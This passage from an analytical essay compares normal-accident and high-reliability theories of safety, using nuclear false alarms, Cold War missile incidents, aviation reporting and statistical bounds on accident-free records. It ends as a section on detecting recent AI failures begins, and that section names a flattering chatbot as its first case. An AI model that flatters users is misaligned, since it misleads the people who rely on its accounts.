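Redundancy also affects false alarms. Suppose a nation has two independent detectors, each of which misses one attack in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 checks when there is no attack. How often the pair misses an attack or raises a false alarm depends on how the nation's commanders combine the two signals.

- *Act if either detector signals an attack*: they miss only one attack in a million, but false alarms nearly double, to about two in every 1,000 checks.
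- *Act only if both signal an attack*: false alarms fall to one in a million, but they miss about two attacks in every 1,000.

Either rule makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Before June 1980, SAC readied its bombers under something close to the first rule, a literal case of responding strongly to a weak signal. The two-sensor check in the warning system worked more like the second rule. The combination is reasonable because SAC could reverse an alert, but nobody could recall a missile.

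A false alarm can be dangerous if the other side reacts to the alert it triggers. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and order their own, which American sensors could then detect. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Two warning systems that respond to each other are tightly coupled, even if each is well designed.

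After June 1980, the Air Force told SAC's duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also changed the line-checking messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and it gave its staff a display of what they were sending. These changes dealt well with the known fault, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued and that computers at NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently.

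### Design, improvisation or luck

A high-reliability theorist can read this history as a success. Staff recognized every one of these alarms as false before anyone launched a weapon, even when they had never seen that kind of fault. Hart and Goldwater took this view of the June 1980 alarms, writing that "the total system worked properly" because people correctly evaluated the machines' false information, and that the country was in no way close to nuclear war.

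Practice helps explain why the staff were good at this. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. Hart and Goldwater counted only four threat assessment conferences, the next stage, in that period. None led to the final stage, which would have included the president. The operators had far more experience with false alarms than the Three Mile Island crew had with stuck valves.

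GAO was less reassured. GAO officials recalled in 1985 testimony that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither verdict covers how much the system's design helped prevent such reactions, which varies considerably between the cases.

The warning system's design was the main reason staff caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars track a solid object, so one harmless event is unlikely to cause a false warning from both. The designers expected some false warnings and gave staff a way to check them that mostly bypassed the faulty equipment, although they had not foreseen leaking test data or a chip that wrote 2s. The check is therefore a product of anticipation as well as of early detection. Staff can use it without knowing what caused the warning, just as a carrier landing can be aborted without a diagnosis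 of the problem.

The response at Volk Field depended much more on improvisation. Nobody had planned to use a car with flashing lights as a safeguard against a wrongly wired alarm. Someone understood the situation and used what was available, as high-reliability theory would predict. But if the telephone call had taken slightly longer, the interceptors would have been in the air. That would still have been many steps from nuclear war, as Sagan told Racket, but each pilot would have had control of a nuclear weapon and believed that war had begun.

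Luck probably mattered most at Thule, where the outcome depended on how damaged bombs behaved, but it also helped in June 1980. The faulty chip sent random numbers to different command posts, and two of the three clues that exposed it came from this randomness. If it had sent the same plausible numbers everywhere, the sensor check would have been the only clue left.

Sagan notes that the sensor check could also have been compromised, for instance by a false alert during a Soviet missile test. In March 1980 the Soviet Union did launch four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the satellites would have confirmed that real missiles were in flight. Such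 a coincidence is unlikely if the events are unrelated, but a similar coincidence, between a test tape and a satellite, caused Moorestown's false alarm.

The time available depended partly on policy as well as on the missile's flight time. Hart and Goldwater give a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based Soviet missile, but much less for one from a submarine. Odom said that during another false alarm, about a submarine missile off Oregon, he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The six or eight minutes that NORAD needed in November 1979 would have been too long in that case. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command cited in the Archive's 2012 account, argues that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans came to include launching missiles while an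 attack was still under way. Such plans shorten *H* because they give commanders a reason to act without waiting to confirm a warning.

Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Those safeguards may all fail for the same reason, because most of the staff involved had the same training, looked at the same displays and worked under the same political tension. Sagan thought that in a serious crisis the staff might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or done something worse.

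Repeated false alarms could also make staff too slow to believe a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Despite their confidence, Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after staff decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

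## Learning from close calls

After the chip failure of June 1980, NORAD changed its line-checking messages so that the same fault could no longer look like an attack. High-reliability theorists expect a good organization to learn this way. Staff add each failure they catch to the list of known hazards, so early detection should gradually fill the gaps left by the original hazard analysis. An organization that started with a poor list could then end up with a good one, provided it survived the failures in between.

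### From a report to a safeguard

A close call makes a system safer only after several people have acted on it. Someone has to report it, and someone else has to investigate why it happened. Managers then have to change the equipment, the procedure or the training, and other units with the same weakness have to hear about it and make the same change. After the 1977 close call at Davis-Besse, people reported and investigated what had happened, but an engineer's warning never reached Three Mile Island.

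Losses at each step multiply. If 80 percent of close calls get through each of the four steps, the share that leads to a safeguard everywhere it is needed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Persuading staff to report every close call would raise this only to about 51 percent, because the other three steps would still lose as many as before.

Investigation also takes people with time and knowledge. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols followed two nuclear power facilities over several years. They found that how each organization distributed attention, knowledge and resources influenced whether staff recognized potential problems and how they interpreted them. An organization that cuts its spare capacity may therefore lose some of its ability to learn as well as to respond.

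### How much is still unseen

Even an organization that learns from every failure needs to know how far its list is from complete. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let *N* be the number of failures recorded so far, and let *n*₁ be the number of kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

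If a plant has recorded 200 failures and 30 kinds have occurred once, the chance is about 30/200, or 15 percent.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 200 failures from the records. It would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if it was the only one of its kind. That is true of 30 of the 200, so a failure picked at random had a 15 percent chance of being new. The next failure should have about the same chance, if it comes from the same source as the others.

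The list may fill up slowly. Suppose the plant's common failures are all on record, and it also has 183 rare kinds, each of which accounts for one failure in 1,000. After 200 failures, about 30 of the rare kinds would have occurred once, which matches the example. The expected chance that the next failure is new would then fall as follows.

| Failures recorded | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
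|---|---|
| 200 | 15% |
| 400 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |

The plant would need ten times as many failures to cut the chance to a sixth of what it was. This might be acceptable if the failures are dropped tools, but not if some could destroy the plant.

The estimate assumes that the system and its use stay the same. If engineers install new equipment or managers run the plant harder, old records give little information about the new kinds of failure that may follow. The estimate also depends on how finely investigators sort failures. If they file ten different valve faults under "valve", they will have fewer kinds that occurred once, and the list will look more complete than it is. Failures that nobody noticed or reported are missing from the records. The estimate covers how often new kinds of failure occur but not how severe they are.

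Successful repairs also break the assumption. Suppose a plant has 100 failures a year, 15 of them of new kinds, and its engineers permanently fix every known kind. About 15 failures a year would remain, all of new kinds. The plant would be much safer, but its staff would have no experience of any failure they still faced. A low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence that the dangerous ones are gone. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that in many industries the count of minor incidents and injuries has stopped improving, and that large fatal accidents sometimes occur there unexpectedly.

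### The missiles at Malmstrom

Sagan doubted that organizations learn as reliably as this account requires. He called one chapter of *The Limits of Safety* "Learning by Trial and Terror". In the abstract of his 1995 talk, *Limits of safety*, he gave parochial interests as one reason organizations learn too little from accidents and near-accidents. People protect their own unit's mission, reputation and careers, which an honest report of a close call can threaten.

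One of his cases comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the first Minuteman nuclear missiles were arriving when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, by the base historian Hallsell (2022), reports that the Air Force had accepted the missiles before Boeing's technicians finished testing them, and that no one was entirely sure they would work. General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, ordered Colonel Burton Andrus to find a way to launch them. Andrus's staff improvised, and the first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October.

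Connor reports in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* that Sagan described a more serious case in a talk shortly before his book came out. Sagan said that officers at Malmstrom rigged the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and without authorization from Washington, and that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities.

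The Air Force's own histories support part of this account. Hallsell confirms that the crews improvised. *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ritter, 2012) adds that SAC wanted every missile on alert, including those set up for training, and that crews had special orders to bypass certain safety regulations to make missiles usable. Neither historian mentions that missiles could be launched without permission or that evidence was altered, so those two charges rest on Sagan's research. The histories also make it harder to blame only the officers at the base, because the pressure to get the missiles working came from the head of SAC.

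If Sagan is right, learning failed at Malmstrom because the people who knew about the hazard had strong reasons to hide it. The Air Force recorded almost the opposite lesson. Andrus later said that no one had yet invented a weapon system that professional airmen "could not outsmart", and Hallsell writes that the missile's success helped persuade the defense secretary to authorize 1,000 of the missiles. Participants in the near-miss experiments made a similar mistake when they took a harmless outcome as a sign of good management.

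The case is also awkward for high-reliability theory because the staff did something the theory recommends. They knew their equipment well and improvised a solution from what they had. But according to Sagan, one of the things they worked around was a safeguard against starting a nuclear war.

### A test launch in the middle of a crisis

In a second case from the same week, nobody broke a rule. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the crisis began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on the nine missiles around it but left the test missile as it was. According to Sagan's book, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the base launched it over the Pacific at 4:00 a.m. on 26 October. Political leaders in Washington, who were closely watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about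 the launch and had given no further order for it.

Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads at Vandenberg and then mistaken the test for an attack. Sagan said that no one in the responsible organizations had thought this through. In his Arms Control Wonk post, Michael Krepon was less sure. He thought the base commander might have missed the connection or wanted to send the Soviet leadership a message. Krepon also pointed out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. A better Soviet detection system might have made the test more dangerous.

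Nobody at Vandenberg would have had an obvious reason to report a close call, since the missile flew as planned on a date that senior officers had already approved. The test was hazardous because the crisis had changed what a routine launch meant to people on the other side of the world. An organization can learn from its failures only if someone recognizes them as failures, and at Vandenberg that required knowing about both the test schedule and the crisis.

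The same problem limits the Good-Turing estimate. A complete record of earlier tests at Vandenberg, however many there were, would have contained no case of this kind, because the conditions that made it dangerous had not existed before.

### Secrecy and slow repairs

Close calls can also drop out of the records that later staff would learn from. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes how crashes of nuclear-armed B-52s later vanished from official histories. The Strategic Air Command's top-secret 1963 history of the Cuban missile crisis omits a U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet territory. The Air Force took over 13 years to answer the National Security Archive's request for this history, plus another five on appeal, according to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. Officers with the right clearance could presumably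 have read it much earlier, but they would not have learned about the U-2 from it.

Secrecy also kept the engineers who designed the bombs from learning about accidents. Bob Peurifoy, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, later said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the information. He became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports, which frightened him badly. By then, his colleagues had worked out how to make a bomb much safer in a fire or a crash. Their design used an arming signal that nothing in nature could reproduce, barriers to keep stray electricity away from the detonators, and essential parts that would fail before the barriers did.

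Peurifoy wanted to refit the older bombs, but the military resisted changes to weapons it already had. Some managers at Sandia also objected, partly because a refit would suggest that the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect. Older weapons that did not meet safety standards set in 1968 stayed on alert until 1990. The engineers had identified the hazard and designed the remedy, so most of this delay came after the investigation, in getting the change made.

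After a bomber crashed near Thule in January 1968, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air and kept them on runways instead, ready to take off on warning of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) attributes the change partly to early-warning radars, which could give at least 15 minutes' notice. The Strategic Air Command could therefore end the flights and still be able to retaliate. The flights had continued after another bomber on airborne alert crashed at Palomares, Spain, two years earlier.

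Ending the flights removed one hazard but increased the country's dependence on its warning system, which produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Changes made in response to an accident often have this kind of effect. They may be well worth making, but they leave the old list of failures out of date.

Sagan's cases show that interests and secrecy can block learning even where a failure to learn could be disastrous. They do not show how often this happens, because he looked for close calls and did not count how many led to effective changes. According to a review by Purcell (1999), *The Limits of Safety* also used later events, such as the US nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes. That is a better test than counting new rules, since people can write a rule and still repeat the mistake. Sagan remained pessimistic, writing in *On the Brink*,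 a later review of a book on nuclear accidents, that US nuclear policy still too often appeared to assume that accidents would not happen.

### The exchange of 1994

In 1994, the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate on Sagan's book. Perrow welcomed the book as an addition to his own theory. Sagan called for a political theory of reliability, which would give more weight to power and conflicting interests inside organizations. La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up", and he and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder to Perrow.

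La Porte and Rochlin denied claiming that good organization can rule out accidents. According to Bourrier, La Porte also rejected the idea that the two theories compete, and said that the Berkeley research could count as a continuation of Perrow's work. Perrow did not adopt this view. He also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had lost their objectivity by spending so long with the people they studied.

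Rochlin had already written in 1993 that a label was necessary but that "high-reliability organization" was an unfortunate one, because it implied that the group had measured organizations against an absolute, fixed standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. That name would have made the theory more modest, because an organization can seek reliability and still have an accident.

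The exchange established that neither side believed accidents could be eliminated, but it did not make either theory easier to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the absence of such accidents in the past does not rule out one in the future, so even a clean record cannot refute Perrow. The two sides still disagreed about how much good organization lowers the risk, and whether the reduction is enough to justify running the most dangerous technologies.

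Later critics blamed the stalemate partly on the theories themselves. Leveson and colleagues argue that the two schools talked past each other because they had not defined their terms. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, makes a similar complaint about Perrow's concepts, and adds that they apply to only a very small category of accidents. He also objects that adding group interests and power to the theory replaces it instead of expanding it. His logic seems right, because an officer hiding a hazard to protect his career is a different kind of cause from complexity or tight coupling, and could also lead to an accident in a simple system.

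For learning, though, it hardly matters which theory Sagan's evidence supports. The Berkeley researchers watched daily work and talked to the people doing it, while Sagan and Perrow relied mostly on documents written after something had gone wrong. Each method is likely to miss some of what the other finds. An observer on a carrier can see officers praise a sailor for reporting a lost tool, but may never learn what those officers leave out of a report to Washington. Both accounts could be accurate, because the sailor's report stopped flying for part of a day, whereas an honest report from Malmstrom might have ended several careers.

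### Confidential reporting in aviation

If people hide close calls because they fear the consequences, one remedy is to protect those who report them. US civil aviation has done this since the mid-1970s, which was about a decade before the Berkeley studies began.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a failure to spread a warning. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

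The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licenses over an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. When a report points to a hazard, NASA can alert the airline, airport or manufacturer able to fix it.

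The protection clearly gets people to report, since NASA has received more than a million reports. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because airlines also acquired alarms that warn of rising ground, better simulators and better crew training in the same period, and there was no comparable country-sized group of airlines without the reporting program. The number of reports is also ambiguous, because a higher count could mean more close calls or more willingness to report them, as with the error counts in Edmondson's hospital units.

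NASA can pass on a warning but cannot make anyone act on it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data. In March 2025 it reported that a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the airport 85 times since October 2021. Pilots had been reporting close encounters there for years, but the FAA restricted the helicopter traffic only after the collision.

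## What the studied organizations knew and what their records prove

Aviation staff can learn from a near miss partly because they already know a great deal about how aircraft behave. The organizations in the early high-reliability studies also knew a great deal about their own technology. According to the strong form of the theory, HROs stay safe by detecting failures early rather than by anticipating them. But if these organizations had already anticipated most of the ways their technology could fail, we can learn little from their success about how early detection would work without that knowledge.

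### How much they knew in advance

La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991, as quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that people in HROs make decisions knowing almost everything technical about their work, but fear being lulled into thinking they have prepared for every contingency. Their drive for predictability has also given them stable technical processes that they understand well.

Weick and Sutcliffe seem to disagree, since they write that the people who run HROs don't fully understand their own systems. Part of the difference is probably that the two pairs had different organizations in mind. Weick and Sutcliffe include hospital emergency departments and wildland firefighting crews, who can hardly know a new patient or a new fire as well as air traffic controllers know their airspace. People can also know how every machine works without knowing how tired operators will use it.

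Weick and Sutcliffe share the Berkeley group's doubts about trial and error, "since in many cases the first error will also be the last trial." Staff in that position have to know beforehand which errors they must avoid, even if they do not know every way those errors could happen.

### Events that must never happen

Schulman (2021), who has studied critical infrastructure with Emery Roe, describes how this foresight works in practice. Managers begin with a few events that "must not happen", such as a loss of radiation containment, a collision between airliners or a sudden large-scale blackout. Analysts then trace the chains of error or failure that could lead to each event, including unlikely ones. They also identify the conditions that make those errors more likely, which Schulman calls precursors, and managers try to keep operations well away from these conditions.

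Some precursors are physical, such as excessive temperature or pressure, a missing backup or a lost sensor. Others are organizational, such as overloaded operators, a noisy control room or declining trust between departments. US nuclear plants must also consider accidents worse than those they were designed to withstand, and mistakes in the analysis of the accidents they were designed to withstand.

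Schulman contrasts this standard with ordinary risk assessment, in which managers accept a danger once its estimated probability is low enough. Two "hundred-year" events in consecutive years could be bad luck, and the estimate could still be right, but managers who have promised that an event will never happen cannot use that excuse. No organization can reduce the probability of a disaster to zero, so the standard is better understood as a decision rule that managers cannot dismiss a way a disaster could happen just because it is improbable.

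This is an ambitious form of prior anticipation. Much of the early detection Schulman describes consists of watching for conditions that someone has already connected to a disaster.

He also describes organizations that treat unanalyzed conditions as reason enough to stop. Control operators have shut down reactors because they were uncertain of the reactor's condition or had never experienced such operating conditions before. A controller who announces "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can close a sector of airspace. Managers accept that some of these stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

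Stopping when conditions fall outside earlier analysis can catch some unforeseen failures, but only if operators know which conditions that analysis covered. They will still miss an unforeseen failure that begins under apparently normal conditions. Stopping also helps only if the system has a safe state, as a carrier landing does.

Staff also look for gaps in the analysis. They compare sensors, test how far a model's results depend on its assumptions, and ask in planning meetings what they have left out. Schulman cites a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant who had just revised a procedure and told supervisors not to let their crews believe that everything had been thought of. When staff find a gap, they can add another precursor to the list.

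The organizations that inspired the theory used early detection to check and extend a large body of prior analysis, so the words "rather than prior anticipation" are wrong for them. Their record supports only the weak claim because they never tested the strong one.

### Conditions that few organizations share

Leveson and colleagues argue that several unusual conditions made the studied organizations easier to run safely, so other organizations may not get the same results from the same practices.

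The first condition is slack, and in air traffic control the distance between aircraft provides some of it. Designers also divided the airspace into sectors and phases of flight that barely interact, and they limited how controllers hand off aircraft to each other. Different kinds of flight use different parts of the airspace, and cockpit devices warn pilots who get too close to another aircraft or the ground. These measures make a controller's mistake less likely to spread. Someone had to plan them before the controllers began work, so the slack that helps early detection succeed is partly a product of anticipation.

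Technical knowledge and stable technology also helped these organizations. Leveson and colleagues note that standard engineering methods can reduce risk fairly easily when technical knowledge is complete. Most hazardous systems have to operate without such knowledge because society is unwilling to wait decades for it. When they wrote in 2009, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, mainly because attempts to introduce new technology had failed. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, the largest being the arrival of jets. Companies that compete by changing their products cannot keep their technology unchanged for that long.

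Finally, the studied organizations had few reasons to put other goals ahead of safety. In peacetime, a carrier's crew can postpone flying in bad weather without serious consequences, but in wartime the ship has to serve a larger military operation. By contrast, before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. In medicine, a doctor may not be able to find the right choice by putting safety first, since the risk of a treatment often has to be weighed against the risk of withholding it.

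Leveson and colleagues found only one program, the US Navy's SUBSAFE, that had clearly succeeded in putting safety above everything else. It covers submarine hull integrity and the systems that help a crew recover from flooding. The Navy had not lost a submarine through a failure of hull integrity in the program's 45 years. However, this hazard is narrow and rarely conflicts with other goals, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. The Navy manages other submarine hazards with more traditional methods, and has had losses.

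The argument about goals is less convincing than the others. The organizations did face conflicting goals, since one of the first three in the Berkeley studies was a commercial electric utility, and the Navy cut one carrier's training to save money. But these conflicts may have been milder than elsewhere because, as Schulman suggests, the public dreads nuclear accidents and plane crashes so much that managers can count on steady money, political support and regulation for preventing them.

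### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues also argue that both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists confuse reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbors, and a plant that never operates is safe but produces nothing. The Chernobyl accident happened even though nuclear plants of that design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

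The distinction matters because an accident can happen without any component failing. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars in 1999. Its engines were supposed to slow its descent until sensors detected that it had touched down. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while it was still in the air.

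The signals were normal and expected when the legs unfolded, so the legs had not malfunctioned. The software and the engines also followed their requirements. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact. Testing each component against its own specification would not have revealed the problem, because every component would have passed.

Early detection during the flight could not have saved the lander either, because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the software that controlled the engines detected no fault. The mistake would have been easier to catch by anticipation, during design, if someone who knew about the signals from the legs had discussed them with the people writing the software.

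The same thing can happen with human decisions. Leveson and colleagues cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen's analysis of a ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the sailing. A decision that made sense for one part of the operation could become dangerous in combination with the others, and the people involved did not know how their decisions would combine.

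As an alternative, Leveson and colleagues propose that engineers specify the conditions a system must always maintain, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then ask how the people and machines controlling the system could violate each one, for instance by relying on an incorrect model of what is happening, as the lander's software did. Like Schulman's account, this method begins with the outcomes to prevent and doesn't require a complete list of component failures. But someone still has to think of the dangerous interaction, or at least design the system so that the interaction cannot do harm.

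### What high-reliability theorists can answer

High-reliability theorists have good replies to parts of this critique. Operators who shut down a reactor fail to deliver electricity but protect the public, so they do not equate steady output with safety. By "high reliability", Schulman mostly means reliably preventing particular disasters. These replies answer the charge that the theory ignores the difference, but they do not show that alert operators could find a dangerous interaction between parts that all work correctly.

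Stable technology does not fully explain the carriers' record either. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that electric utilities and air traffic control relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams. The Navy did well with a young and largely inexperienced crew, even though it replaced half its officers each year and had to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. The equipment changed slowly, but new people still had to learn how to use it, and the practices the researchers observed plausibly explain how they did.

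The best reply is Schulman's argument that truly unknowable dangers seldom cause major infrastructure accidents. He cites Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where people could have known about the danger, or did know but failed to tell the right person or were disregarded. He calls such dangers "unknown knowns". The Mars Polar Lander fits this description fairly well, because the signals from its legs were expected. If most accidents are like this, practices that help people share and question information could prevent many of them, even where nobody has close to full technical knowledge.

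This would extend the theory well beyond the settled technologies that researchers studied to develop it. But Schulman's examples come from inquiries after the accidents, when investigators knew which piece of information mattered. Perrow's objection that it was buried among thousands of other warnings applies here too. Under this reply, organizations still need foresight, since the remedy is to make better use of what people already know or could work out. Schulman also offers the COVID-19 pandemic as a case where uncertainty may make reliability the wrong standard for judging managers.

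### Choosing organizations by their records

Researchers chose HROs to study because of their good records, so it is hard to show that the organizations' practices caused those records. Roberts also notes that the original studies covered parts of organizations that did not necessarily represent the whole.

An example shows how little a researcher can learn this way. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous organizations, half of them mindful. An ordinary organization has a one percent chance of a serious accident each year, and mindful organizing cuts this to half a percent. The expected numbers after 20 years are as follows.

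| Record after 20 years | Mindful | Ordinary | Share that are mindful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 452 | 409 | 52% |
| At least one accident | 48 | 91 | 35% |

Half of all the organizations use mindful practices, which halve the risk of an accident. A researcher who studied only the accident-free organizations would find the practices in 52 percent of them. If the practices had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent, and a researcher with a few dozen cases could not distinguish 52 percent from 50.

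The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose 90 percent of all hazardous organizations train their staff to report errors, and the training does nothing. A researcher would then find it in about 90 percent of the successful ones and might well conclude that it caused their success. To avoid both mistakes, the researcher has to also study organizations that had accidents.

Weick and Sutcliffe write that they are interested mainly in the practices of HROs rather than their outcomes. That focus is reasonable for describing how reliable organizations work, but a manager who adopts the practices to prevent accidents needs evidence about outcomes.

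### Studies that measure mindful organizing

This evidence can come from measuring the practices in many similar workplaces, whatever their records, and comparing the results. Hospitals suit this approach because medication errors and patient falls are much more common than reactor accidents. Vogus and Sutcliffe studied hospital nursing units this way in 2007. According to Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles (2022), in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, they found that units with more mindful organizing had fewer medication errors and patient falls.

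This is better evidence than a collection of success stories. If mindful units report a larger share of their errors and still have fewer reports, the real difference in errors is larger than the recorded one. Suppose that nurses in an ordinary unit make 100 medication errors and report 40 percent of them, while nurses in a mindful unit report 60 percent. The mindful unit would have to make a third fewer errors to have the same 40 reports. Falls are probably a better measure, because a patient on the floor is harder to overlook than a wrong dose.

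However, the result does not establish that mindful organizing prevented the errors. Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles list careful staff selection, extensive training and trust among the likely sources of mindful organizing. A unit with better-trained nurses might make fewer errors because of their training alone. Low error rates could also lead to high ratings, since nurses who rarely see anything go wrong may rate their unit highly. Complacent staff could produce the same pattern by overrating their alertness and overlooking their errors.

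The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. A hospital might spend much more on practices that prevented 30 percent of falls than on practices that prevented three percent. Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles give only the direction when they summarize these findings. They also cite links between mindful organizing and attention to weak signals, compliance with safety rules, job satisfaction and creativity. Some of these may help prevent accidents, but a study of job satisfaction cannot show that they do.

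Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles write that research on these outcomes has flourished, "driven by the efforts to prove its benefits". Researchers who hope to prove a benefit may be less likely to publish a study that finds none, and readers who see only the favorable results would then overestimate the effect.

*Investigating and operationalising the mindful organising construct in an Air Traffic Control organisation* (Callari, McDonald and Kirwan, 2019) examines a center in Maastricht that directs high-altitude flights over the Benelux countries and northwest Germany. The researchers interviewed nine controllers and four managers from the safety staff, and observed three pairs of controllers for 45 minutes each. The center already had very few serious incidents, and it helped choose the interviewees, none of whom were new controllers. A study like this can show how staff at one successful center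 share information, but not how many accidents that sharing prevents.

Hospitals could run a stronger test by training randomly chosen units in the five practices and counting falls in both the trained and untrained units. Random assignment would account for most differences in staffing and patients, and researchers could check the records against direct observation. A clear reduction in falls would be good evidence that the practices prevent familiar harms. It would be weaker evidence about unforeseen failures, because falls are already a known risk in every hospital.

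### What an accident-free record proves

Nuclear weapons probably have the most impressive record in this debate. As of 2026, they had existed for about 81 years, and none had ever detonated by accident. That record alone falls well short of proving that the organizations in charge of them are very safe.

Suppose that accidental detonations happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is then

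e^(−*rT*).

To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, we look for the value of *r* at which 81 years without a detonation would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−81*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / 81 ≈ 3.0 / 81 ≈ 0.037.

At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 3.7 percent a year, or one accidental detonation every 27 years. Statisticians often estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of years without an accident.

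The true rate may be far below this limit. The table shows how likely the record would be at several possible rates and what each rate would mean for the next 50 years.

| Accidental detonations per year | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 20% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 84% |

If the chance of an accidental detonation were one percent a year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of getting through the past 81 years without one, so the accident-free record isn't surprising. But the same rate implies a 39 percent chance of at least one accidental detonation in the next 50 years. We would need about 3,000 years without an accident to show from the record alone that the rate is below 0.1 percent a year.

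Counting every weapon separately does not change the upper limit for the whole arsenal. If the world had an average of 20,000 weapons over this period, the record would cover about 1.6 million weapon-years, and the upper limit would be less than two detonations per million weapon-years. Multiplying that rate by 20,000 weapons gives the same 3.7 percent a year for the whole arsenal.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, since the United States stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert in 1968 and kept some older, less safe weapons on alert until 1990. If most of the danger came from those weapons, the earlier years could be left out, but with only 36 years of evidence the limit rises to about 8.3 percent. Hazard analysis gives better evidence than the absence of accidents that the danger has fallen, because engineers found specific hazards in the old designs and removed them.

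The close calls that Sagan collected are further evidence of the rate, but using them requires estimating how likely each was to end in a detonation. People who disagree about the record will probably disagree about those estimates too.

A clean record is more informative when the hazardous operation happens often. Aircraft had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times without one being lost to a recorded error in setting the arresting gear. By the same calculation, the upper limit for such losses is about 12 per million landings. SUBSAFE's 45 years without losing a submarine to a hull failure put the upper limit on the chance of such a loss anywhere in the fleet at about 6.7 percent a year, which would offer little reassurance without the engineering behind it.

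## How quickly recent AI failures were detected and contained

AI developers have no safety record comparable to the aircraft carriers' 250,000 landings, but since 2025 several have published dated accounts of their own failures. For each failure, the dates that matter are when it started, when someone able to act recognized it, and when it stopped doing harm.

### A flattering chatbot

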